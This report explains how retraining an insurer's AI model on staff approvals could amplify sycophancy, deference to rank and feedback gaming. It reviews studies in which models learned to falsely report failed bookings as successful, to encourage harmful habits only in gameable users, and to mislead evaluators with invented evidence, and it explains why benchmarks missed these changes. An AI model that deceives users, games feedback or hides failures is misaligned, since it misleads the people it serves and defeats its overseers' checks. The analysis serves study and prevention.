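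When a model is trained on approvals, the yes-man argument could apply both to handlers who edit drafts to suit the team leader and to the assistant itself. Training favours drafts that handlers will approve, and the claim file often contains a note of what the handler already thinks. If handlers accept drafts that follow their notes more often than drafts that contradict them, training will make drafts that follow the notes more common, even if the assistant has no wish to please.

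This is an inference from a theory about people, and the formula suggests when it should matter. A written note is an almost perfect hint, so m is close to zero. If the handler has spoken to the plumber and the assistant has only the file, b is also small, and following the note is usually right. The danger is greatest when the handler has a firm opinion but the file contains better evidence.

### Rewarding only what someone measures

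The closure target creates a different problem, which *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models formally. A worker decides how much effort to give each of several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays more when those measures are higher. In the main version of the model, the burden of working depends on the worker's total effort, however they divide it.

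Suppose a claims handler has two tasks, closing claims and investigating them, and earns a bonus only for closures. An extra hour of either task is equally tiring, but only closing claims earns more money. The handler therefore moves every hour they can from investigating to closing. A larger bonus may produce more work in total, but none of the extra work will go into investigation.

If handlers will do a reasonable day's work for a fixed wage, and don't much mind how they divide it, the insurer may do better to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected this to crowd out curiosity,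 creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving geography students the answers to a statewide test.

The insurer can easily count closures, but it can't easily tell whether a handler should have asked one more question. If the theory holds, handlers' letters will contain too few questions, and an assistant trained on those letters will learn to ask too few as well. The bonus was meant to affect only the handlers, but it will then also affect the drafts the assistant writes for colleagues who have no target.

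Unlike a worker, a language model doesn't have a limited number of hours, so a quality that the reward ignores needn't decline. The penalty in preference optimisation will tend to keep that quality at the reference model's level, unless it is linked to something that the reward does affect. If the reward favours closing claims quickly, correct spelling should persist because it doesn't delay closure, but requests for a second inspection probably won't, because they keep claims open.

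Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that, besides changing the bonus, an employer can restrict what workers do, or put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. By analogy, the insurer could require a second inspection for certain claims, or collect feedback from reviewers who have no closure target.

### When staff and the assistant learn from each other

Even without bad incentives, an organisation can lose good judgement if its members copy one another too quickly. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation with a shared "code" of accepted beliefs and practices. Reality in the simulation is a list of facts, each either +1 or −1. Members start with some correct beliefs, some wrong ones and some gaps, and the code starts empty. In each period, members may adopt the code's beliefs, while the code moves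 towards the majority view among members with more correct beliefs than the code. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, usually with some errors left.

The faster members adopted the code's beliefs, the less accurate the code tended to be in the end, because quick learners gave up correct minority beliefs before the code could absorb them. Results were best when the code learned quickly from members and they learned slowly from it. When members conformed quickly, moderate staff turnover also helped. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they brought back beliefs that everyone else had dropped.

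If the assistant is treated as the code in March's model, habits that few people share may be lost. Suppose one handler always asks for photographs of the pipe, which often settle whether a leak was sudden. If that handler starts accepting drafts that don't ask for photographs, the habit could disappear before a retraining round picks it up. Frequent retraining would help in March's model, provided that handlers kept working in their own ways between rounds.

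March's code learns only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. The insurer is worse off because it can't readily identify such people and trains on everybody's letters. But it has the advantage that its handlers, unlike March's members, check their beliefs directly against reality whenever a builder opens up a wall and finds the pipe.

### How training amplifies a behaviour

None of these economic models shows how far a bias in feedback would move a language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for a single round of preference optimisation. They start from the objective described earlier, in which β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing k for 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger optimisation pressure, the best possible solution is

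π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(k·r(x,y)) / Z.

This is the same reweighting as when people choose among many outputs, with Z making the probabilities add up to one.

Now let g be any feature of a response that a researcher can score, such as 1 if the response agrees with a false statement in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The central theorem is

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z,

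where Cov is the covariance, calculated over the responses that the starting model would give. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes with high values of e^(k·r) among the starting model's own responses. Under light pressure there is a simpler test, which is whether responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward than responses without it.

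The theorem applies to local targets as well as agreement, because g could record whether a letter refuses a claim or omits a second inspection. Nobody has to reward either behaviour deliberately. For example, if staff rate short letters higher and the assistant's short letters refuse claims more often than its long ones, refusals will increase.

Shapira and colleagues then ask how agreement comes to earn a higher reward. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and only comparisons between a response that agrees with the false statement and one that corrects it can favour agreement as such. For each such pair, the researchers take the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the agreeing response, then average over all pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the reward advantage of agreement. For example, if raters pick agreement 62%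 of the time in every such pair, the advantage is about 0.5. If the reward model only approximates their choices, agreement is guaranteed a higher reward only when the average exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the error.

This bias favours whatever the person in the conversation already believes, so collecting feedback from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove it. Suppose half the insurer's handlers are sceptical about leak claims and half are sympathetic, and each prefers drafts that match their own notes. Their combined feedback is neutral about refusals but still rewards agreement. The retrained assistant might be harsh with the sceptical handlers' customers and lenient with the others, while its overall refusal rate stays the same.

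Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief. If shared mistakes explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. The conjecture matters for staff feedback because the handler who writes the note usually also accepts or edits the draft.

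The paper's experiments used three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The researchers took quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting responses did on the rest. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets, so differences in style may account for some of the gap.

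The direction of the gap predicted how optimisation affected sycophancy. The researchers drew several responses from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, drawing more responses made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic, and on the other prompts it made sycophancy less likely. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is little guide to how large the bias would be among employees, since they did not provide the comparisons. The experiment also did not repeat the cycle of feedback and training.

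### Five rounds of a small bias

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows what repeated retraining could add. Suppose some handlers' notes contain a false premise, such as that the policy never covers leaks behind a wall, and the original assistant goes along with it in 30% of its drafts on those claims. Suppose also that a draft that accepts the premise always earns 0.5 more reward than one that corrects it, and that the optimisation pressure k is 1.

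In this case, the theorem implies that each round multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A share of 30% means odds of 0.43, which become 0.71 after one round, or a share of 41%. The table continues the calculation and adds a case in which agreement earns 0.5 less than correction.

| Round | Continual training, advantage 0.5 | Restarting, advantage 0.5 | Continual training, advantage −0.5 |
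|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% | 14% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% | 5% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 3% |

In the columns for continual training, each round uses the previous version as its reference model. If the penalty always used the original model as its reference, fully optimised continual training would also stay at 41%.

Restarting from the original model gives 41% only while the reward stays the same. If handlers got used to agreeable drafts, and the advantage of agreement in the next batch of feedback rose from 0.5 to 0.7, restarting would give 46%.

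Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little agreement to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with a false premise. If the assistant started at 1% instead of 30%, one round would raise the share to only 1.6%. Continual training with the same advantage would still raise it to 11% after five rounds and 60% after ten. A reassuring result after the first round could therefore mislead the insurer.

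The example's weakest assumption is that the advantage stays constant. It might shrink if handlers become more alert as bad drafts accumulate. There would also be less data for measuring it, since at 84% agreement only 27% of randomly chosen pairs of drafts would contain one of each kind.

### Why staff might penalise flattery

Employees differ from the people who rate chatbots in ways that could make the advantage negative. They know the subject, they may have to live with the results, and they can lose time when a flattering draft causes trouble later. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post wrote that disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing in their own workplaces, and suspected this was more common in engineering and applied science. This is only an anecdote, but a handler who enjoys catching the assistant's mistakes would push the feedback away from agreement.

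Whether a handler benefits from accepting a draft with a false premise can depend on who deals with the appeals. Suppose that such a draft saves the handler 20 minutes, but one in ten of these letters leads to an appeal that takes four hours, an average of 24 minutes per letter. A handler who deals with their own appeals loses an average of four minutes per letter, while a handler whose appeals go to another department saves 20 minutes.

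Mistakes may also surface long after staff approve a draft. An insurer may log a letter as accepted on Friday and receive the appeal three months later, after the letter has been used as a good example in several retraining rounds. Loan officers face a similar delay, since a bad loan can look sound until the borrower stops paying. Staff who remember earlier appeals may reject the next flattering draft, but the first ones will stay in the data as successes unless someone relabels them.

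Expertise helps when the handler can see that a premise is false, as most physicians in the hospital audit could with the invented splint. It helps less when the false premise is the handler's own mistake, or when the handler knows that the team leader believes it.

Staff expertise could strengthen a model's tendency to agree. If experienced handlers' notes are right 95% of the time, drafts that follow them will usually deserve approval. A reward model that can't check the facts of a leak may learn only that following the note is good, and so favor drafts that follow the 5% of notes that are wrong. Shapira and colleagues' measure of bias uses only prompts with false premises, so it doesn't cover this spillover from cases where agreement was correct.

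The covariance is negative only if drafts that endorse a false premise have a lower average e^(k·r) than drafts from the same model that correct it. Counting how often staff prefer each kind isn't enough to show this. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still give it a lower average reward, if a few agreeing responses lose very heavily.

Suppose nine in ten agreeing drafts each beat a correcting draft 60% of the time, while the tenth flatters the handler so crudely that everyone notices, and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing drafts then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the correcting draft's. Training with very light optimization pressure would therefore reduce agreement slightly.

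At a pressure of 1, however, the theorem shows agreement rising from 30% to about 37% for the same numbers. Training nearly eliminates the crude drafts and promotes the subtler ones, which still have a small advantage. For agreement to fall at that pressure, staff would have to punish about a third of the agreeing drafts as severely as the crude ones. Occasional outrage at obvious flattery is therefore weak protection unless staff also penalise ordinary agreement with false premises.

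A few outstanding corrections can also reverse the direction of drift. In an example based on one in the paper, every agreeing draft earns a reward of 1, while one correcting draft in ten earns 4 and the rest earn 0. Agreeing drafts earn more on average, and at a pressure of 0.2 their share rises from 30% to 32%. At a pressure of 1 it falls from 30% to 15%, because the few excellent corrections count for much more. A correction that saves a handler from an embarrassing appeal might earn a reward that high, if the handler finds out in time to record it.

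The insurer could estimate the direction before training. It would need past claims in which the handler's note was later shown to be wrong and, for each claim, several drafts from the current assistant that agree with the note and several that correct it. The insurer could then score the drafts with the new reward model to see which kind it rates higher, and by how much. The same scores would determine the size of the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose.

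## Experiments on feedback that can be gamed

Feedback gaming means earning good feedback by means other than doing the task well, such as agreeing with a handler's note to win approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of it over repeated retraining rounds. A language model played all the users, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it would happen with real employees.

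### The booking task

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the current version talked to simulated users, and another model rated its replies from 1 to 10 on their behalf. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, then started the next round from the new weights, which made this continual training. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a form of preference optimisation that needs only single responses marked good or bad, like the drafts in an office's log of accepted and rejected work.

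The booking task is the closest of the four settings to office work. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the assistant sends the details to booking software. In one example, the user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*, and the software returns an error because its database connection has failed. The user sees only what the assistant writes next, not its exchange with the software. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings to replies that mentioned an error.

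Over the rounds, the assistant learned to stop admitting errors. It often told users that the booking had succeeded, which earned a good rating because they could not yet know it had failed. In other conversations it questioned the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed.

The insurer's assistant could develop the same habit. Suppose it tries to look up a customer's policy and the lookup fails. If it reports the failure in its draft, the handler has more work to do, while a draft that confidently cites an exclusion looks finished. Even careful, sceptical handlers could accept the confident draft more often if they can't see that the lookup failed. Training would then favour drafts like it, even though any handler who knew about the failure would object.

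In the other three settings, the simulated users rewarded bad advice more directly. Some wanted encouragement for habits such as drinking or gambling, and the model learned to provide it. Others were undecided about a risk such as trying smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. With users who had political opinions, the model agreed more and more strongly, even when their views were extreme. The original model had mostly behaved well, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Starting with a well-behaved model may therefore not protect the insurer for long, at least if the insurer selects examples this aggressively.

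Versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems. In preliminary experiments, so did models trained only to imitate the best-rated conversations, which is close to training on accepted outputs. These models changed more slowly and less reliably.

### How a model learns to treat users differently

Few people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The model also received a short background note on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving appropriate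 advice to nearly everyone else.

The majority's good feedback didn't cancel out the minority's because training adjusts how a response depends on the whole input, including the background note. Encouraging everyone's bad habits would have led to poor ratings from 98% of users, but doing so only when the note described a gullible person raised the ratings from the other 2% without lowering the rest.

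The cue doesn't have to relate to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harmful habits in people who liked red. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model had to rely on users' later replies, an unreliable cue, to tell them apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded the harm.

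Paid raters have some protection against this, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Employees may lack this protection, because a claim file can contain the handler's name and notes written in a recognisable style. If one handler in fifty accepts letters describing inspections that never took place, the assistant could learn to write such letters for that handler alone. If each handler sends the same number of letters, an auditor who reads 50 letters at random has a 36% chance of seeing none from that handler.

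### Remedies and their side effects

The researchers first tried mixing general safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples probably taught the model how to behave in other conversations without changing what was rewarded in these.

Filtering worked better. Before training, the researchers removed conversations that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified as harmful. They tried prompting it with a plain instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and in another version they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best everywhere.

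In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations but led the assistant to talk users out of booking instead. This avoided the error message without an obvious lie, and the judge often failed to recognise it as harmful. An insurer that filtered out letters with invented policy terms might similarly end up with an assistant that discourages customers from making claims.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge did remove much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that passed. Training data can therefore make a model more harmful even when each example looks acceptable to a reviewer.

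A judge model can also introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause it. Values picked at random pushed the model in either direction.

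### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on their trained models, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users in training were gameable, the model scored the same as before training, because general test questions don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Common sycophancy tests would also miss an assistant that hides failed bookings. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy. Typical methods include giving the model a description of the user to see whether its answers shift, or replying "Are you sure?" to a correct answer. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic.

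Mixing in safety data made this problem worse because it improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the remedy had worked. A better test would use the kinds of cases the organisation handles. For the insurer, these would be claims with failed lookups, missing documents and handlers' notes that contain mistakes. The test would report results for each handler as well as the average.

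Asking the model for its reasons may not help. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### The limits of simulated users

The simulations were unrealistic in at least two ways. The booking software failed every time, and in the risky-advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate the assistant more highly. The paper acknowledges both problems but describes its aim as showing that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not measuring how common it is. It also argues from the 2% result that only a small minority of real users would have to be gameable for the behaviour to emerge.

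This is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but it doesn't show that real people who can be gamed are as consistent as simulated ones. A handler might accept a doubtful letter on Friday and reject a similar one on Monday, which would weaken the link between the cue and the reward. Simulation may still be useful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) cite work in which language models reproduce aspects of human cognition, and they consider training with simulated users promising. But success at imitating people in general would not show that a model can imitate a claims handler under pressure.

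The booking result is less open to this objection, because it depends on users being unable to see the error, and real users wouldn't be able to see it either. It also rests on a weaker assumption, that users would punish an honest report of failure, when some employees would surely prefer to know.

The models were also small and are now old. A newer model might be more honest to begin with, or quicker to find whatever earns approval, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. No one appears to have directly replicated them with newer models or real users.

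### When real people judge the answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators, but only to judge the models before and after a single training run. They recruited 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to check each answer about a long reading passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to check each computer program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The training reward came from automatic substitutes for human judgement. Reward models trained on human evaluations scored the answers to reading questions, and programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

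Evaluators approved more of the trained models' answers, but those answers were hardly more accurate. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 on programs. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. With one reward model, they approved 41.0% of wrong reading answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

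Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The original study's code had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. Carroll is also an author of the booking experiments, so he doesn't doubt feedback gaming in general.

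Chandna and colleagues reran one of the reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They then kept the newer model and the reasoning but restored the original flaws, cutting the passages short for the model in training and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the gaming did not return. The original finding therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so part of the original evidence remains untested.

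A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argues that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. The critics consider these choices bugs. They accept that models have misled people in live products, but attribute this to training on user feedback rather than on paid raters' judgements.

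The critique seriously weakens the case that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but it is less reassuring for an office, where missing information is normal. The insurer's log omits the call to the plumber, and a reward model trained on letters alone can't check a confident refusal against the claim file. In the rerun, giving the models the full passage made a large difference to accuracy. The insurer could likewise give both the assistant and the reward model the whole file.

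Real raters also favor agreement less than the simulations assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human choices between responses. They calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Whose choices | All claims | False moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
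| Public users (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The two responses were most often equally agreeable, and raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. This is evidence against a general human preference for flattery, although the public users rewarded agreement with false moral or personal claims. None of these raters had a manager, and the groups differed so widely that it is hard to predict what employees would do. According to the paper, training on data full of correct claims may also teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. Experienced handlers' notes pose the same risk.

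### Deference to rank and expertise

No published experiment appears to train a model on managers' feedback. Researchers have taken already trained models, given them the same unsupported opinion from different people, and checked whether the models' answers changed. These studies measure how much a model defers when it answers, and that deference may exist before an organisation collects any feedback.

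*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) describes the experiment that most resembles office work. A model plays a senior associate at an audit firm and estimates an amount in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for debts that customers may never pay. The partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief then objects, without evidence, that the estimate is too high or too low. Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5.

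The partner's objection significantly changed the average size of the revision in nine of the twelve settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. In six settings, the partner had a significantly larger effect than the colleague. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, the partner's objection moved the estimate further than when nobody objected, by about 24% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. The colleague's objection had no significant effect. Rank matters for some models, but many also defer to people with no authority over them.

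Some results were more encouraging. When the finance chief pushed for the client's own figure, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-6 at every setting never lowered their estimates. A hint of promotion made models less willing to revise their estimates, and they described the hint as a threat to their independence. When the GPT-6 models and Opus did give way, it was almost always towards the more cautious estimate. It is unclear how this would carry over to insurance, where an assistant might treat either a refusal or a further inspection as the cautious choice.

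A colleague's power over a model may influence it more than the colleague's job title does. In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a model investigates an incident with an internal cause while a simulated colleague wrongly blames a supplier. Across ten models, the investigator publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the investigator. It also opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice-president. Four of the ten models never blamed the supplier in these runs.

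Ma et al. then varied the colleague's job title and power over the investigator separately in 48 runs. The investigator reached the wrong conclusion in 13 of the 24 runs where the colleague had power over it and in 7 of the 24 where the colleague had none. A vice-president's title did not increase errors compared with an engineer's. The test was small and the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the result fits the economic argument that people defer to whoever judges their work.

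Studies disagree about whether models defer more to users who claim expertise. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions with a wrong hint. The models' accuracy was about 60% without a hint and fell to between 15% and 34% when the hint was attributed to a qualified physician. The same hint attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' claims of expertise made little difference, but that opinions in the first person ("I believe") swayed models more than opinions in the third person. Joswin and colleagues point out that the earlier study put the opinion before the question, whereas they put it after.

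A model's deference to an opinion also depends on who is said to hold it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answers to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Seven of eight models abandoned 45–88% of their correct answers when the wrong answer was attributed to the verified source, and most models followed that source more readily than the user. The team leader's view might therefore have more influence as an official-looking note in the claim file than as a remark from the person typing. In three models, Kumar and Chopra could suppress deference to sources while much of the deference to users remained, so training an assistant not to flatter its users may not stop it from following a mistaken guidance note.

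Later training could also amplify any deference the model shows when answering, especially if handlers are reluctant to correct drafts that follow the team leader's note. Testing whether this happens over several rounds would require a separate comparison of model versions.

The insurer could run that comparison on a fixed set of claims, attaching the same mistaken note to each and crediting it once to a trainee and once to the team leader. If the original assistant refuses 30% of the claims with the trainee's note and 40% with the team leader's, the ten-point gap is deference that existed before retraining. If the fifth version refuses 32% and 60%, the gap is 28 points, 18 of which appeared during retraining. To find out whether pressure from the team leader caused the growth, the insurer could train a second assistant on feedback from handlers who didn't know the team leader's opinion and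 see whether its gap grew less.

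## Experiments that repeat training over many rounds

To find out whether a tendency grows during retraining, researchers have to train a series of models and measure each one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this for seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The experiments show what happens when models train on their predecessors' outputs without feedback from staff or anyone else.

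### Training each generation on the last one's outputs

The researchers first trained a model on a small set of AI-written examples to give it one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a gushing mystical tone, cynicism about humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, or "misalignment", for which the examples gave risky financial advice. That model then generated the training data for the next model, and so on.

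GPT-4o-mini scored each generation from 1 to 100 on how strongly its answers to 12 questions showed the trait. A run counted as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. The margin keeps scoring noise from counting as growth, but it also excludes a lasting rise of ten points.

The team tested supervised training on chat answers, supervised training on free-form documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the two supervised methods, each cycle normally restarted from the original model.

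Training on documents amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials. Chat training amplified traits about as rarely, and whether it did depended on tiny details. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

An organisation would usually train on far more than 40 examples. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the mystical tone reassuringly didn't grow, but it didn't fade either, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. Restarting didn't remove the trait, because the data carried it from one model to the next. If the assistant learned to refuse too readily from the insurer's first batch of letters, later versions could inherit the habit without anyone reinforcing it.

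Roe and colleagues also reran chat experiments that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices in sampling and training. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that retrained the seeded model. The second result exaggerates how fragile amplification is, because the retrained model often failed to pick up the trait from so few seed examples, leaving no trait to amplify.

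### When the newest outputs are always preferred

Preference training gave a different result. The researchers started with a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In each cycle, they sampled answers from the latest model and labelled them as preferred, and labelled the original model's answers as rejected. They then trained the latest model on 40 to 160 of these pairs. Training was continual, so each cycle began with the model produced by the previous one.

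Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes nearly to the maximum. Cynicism about humanity rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. The researchers also list sycophancy, the trait most relevant to staff feedback, among those that grew, but report DPO results only for the other four.

Amplification grew reliably when the researchers combined continual training with preference pairs. It mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The same small model showed no significant amplification when they trained it continually on its own documents, so continual training alone wasn't enough to cause it.

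The design strongly favours this result. Every pair teaches the model to become more like its latest version and less like the original, so training widens whatever difference already exists between them. The DPO objective shows how fast this could happen in an ideal case, where each round trains until its loss can fall no further. If preferred answers come from the latest model π_t and rejected ones from the original π_0, the next model is proportional to

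π_ref(y|x) · [π_t(y|x) / π_0(y|x)]^(1/β).

Suppose β is 1, and a trait appears in 20% of the original model's answers and 30% of the seeded model's. In continual training, the reference model is π_t, and the trait's share of answers rises to 42%, 68% and then 95% over three rounds. When each round restarts from the original model, the reference is π_0, which cancels out, so the share stays at 30%.

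However, the researchers used β values of at most 0.4, and at 0.4 the same formula predicts that even a restarted model would go from 30% to 49% in one round. Their restarted models mostly didn't do this, probably because each round of training was too short to get near the ideal solution. The effects of short rounds add up in continual training, but restarting discards them. Restarting may therefore give less protection when each round involves more training. The only restarted setting that amplified a trait used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, although the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

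Superstitious optimism still rose reliably in another version of the experiment, where the rejected answers came from a more recent model, the one two rounds back. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem with repeated DPO. If noisy preferences distort one round's model, and that model becomes the reference for the next round, the distortion carries over into that round's objective.

Roe and colleagues defend the setup as a simplified version of something that could happen, since people may come to prefer whatever a model has made them used to. At the insurer, this would be like showing handlers letters from the old and new assistants side by side, and the handlers choosing the new one every time. When handlers edit a letter, however, the assistant's own draft is the rejected version, so training pushes the assistant away from its current habits wherever handlers correct them.

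### Whether anyone would notice

Amplification usually made the text worse. The superstitiously optimistic chat model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and misaligned documents became terse and repetitive. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because a model with an extreme trait also becomes less useful.

With DPO, the average sentence became much shorter, but GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the text as fairly coherent. An insurer might not notice such changes in its claims letters, though it would certainly notice a letter full of emojis. Handlers with a closure target might even welcome shorter letters.

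Sycophancy was even harder to spot. In the chat runs where it grew, the answers became repetitive in their praise but stayed fluent on the surface, so they could pass a test of writing quality. Yet they endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Staff selection might also weaken the safeguard, since handlers would throw out garbled letters and keep fluent ones with the same slant.

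The paper suggests limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. But the researchers think that always restarting from the original model is probably unrealistic for AI developers, because it would prevent cumulative improvement and limit how specialised a model could become. This objection is weaker for the insurer, which can keep its old letters and train the original model on them again, though the training runs would be longer.

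### Measuring values during training

Roe and colleagues measured traits they had planted, but an organisation needs to detect changes it didn't plan. Bhatia and colleagues came closer to this in *Value Drifts*. They prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and put them to successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

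The team calculated two quantities from these probabilities. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints. Drift time is the fraction of training completed before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest point. If a model's average probability of supporting immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.45, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training, its drift magnitude would be 0.15 and its drift time would be about 0.1.

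Supervised training moved stances quickly. One small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became much more neutral about immigration, with a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, became more supportive. The training data leaned the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions.

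Supervised training may have set these models' stances partly because no earlier instruction training had done so. The insurer's assistant will already have had both supervised and preference training, so its values may be harder to change.

Preference training on standard datasets changed stances less, as noted earlier, but some shifts were large enough to matter to an organisation. On climate change, for instance, a method called SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

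The training method mattered more when the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training a Llama model to prefer pro-immigration answers raised its support for immigration by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but left it unchanged with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. The researchers attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift.

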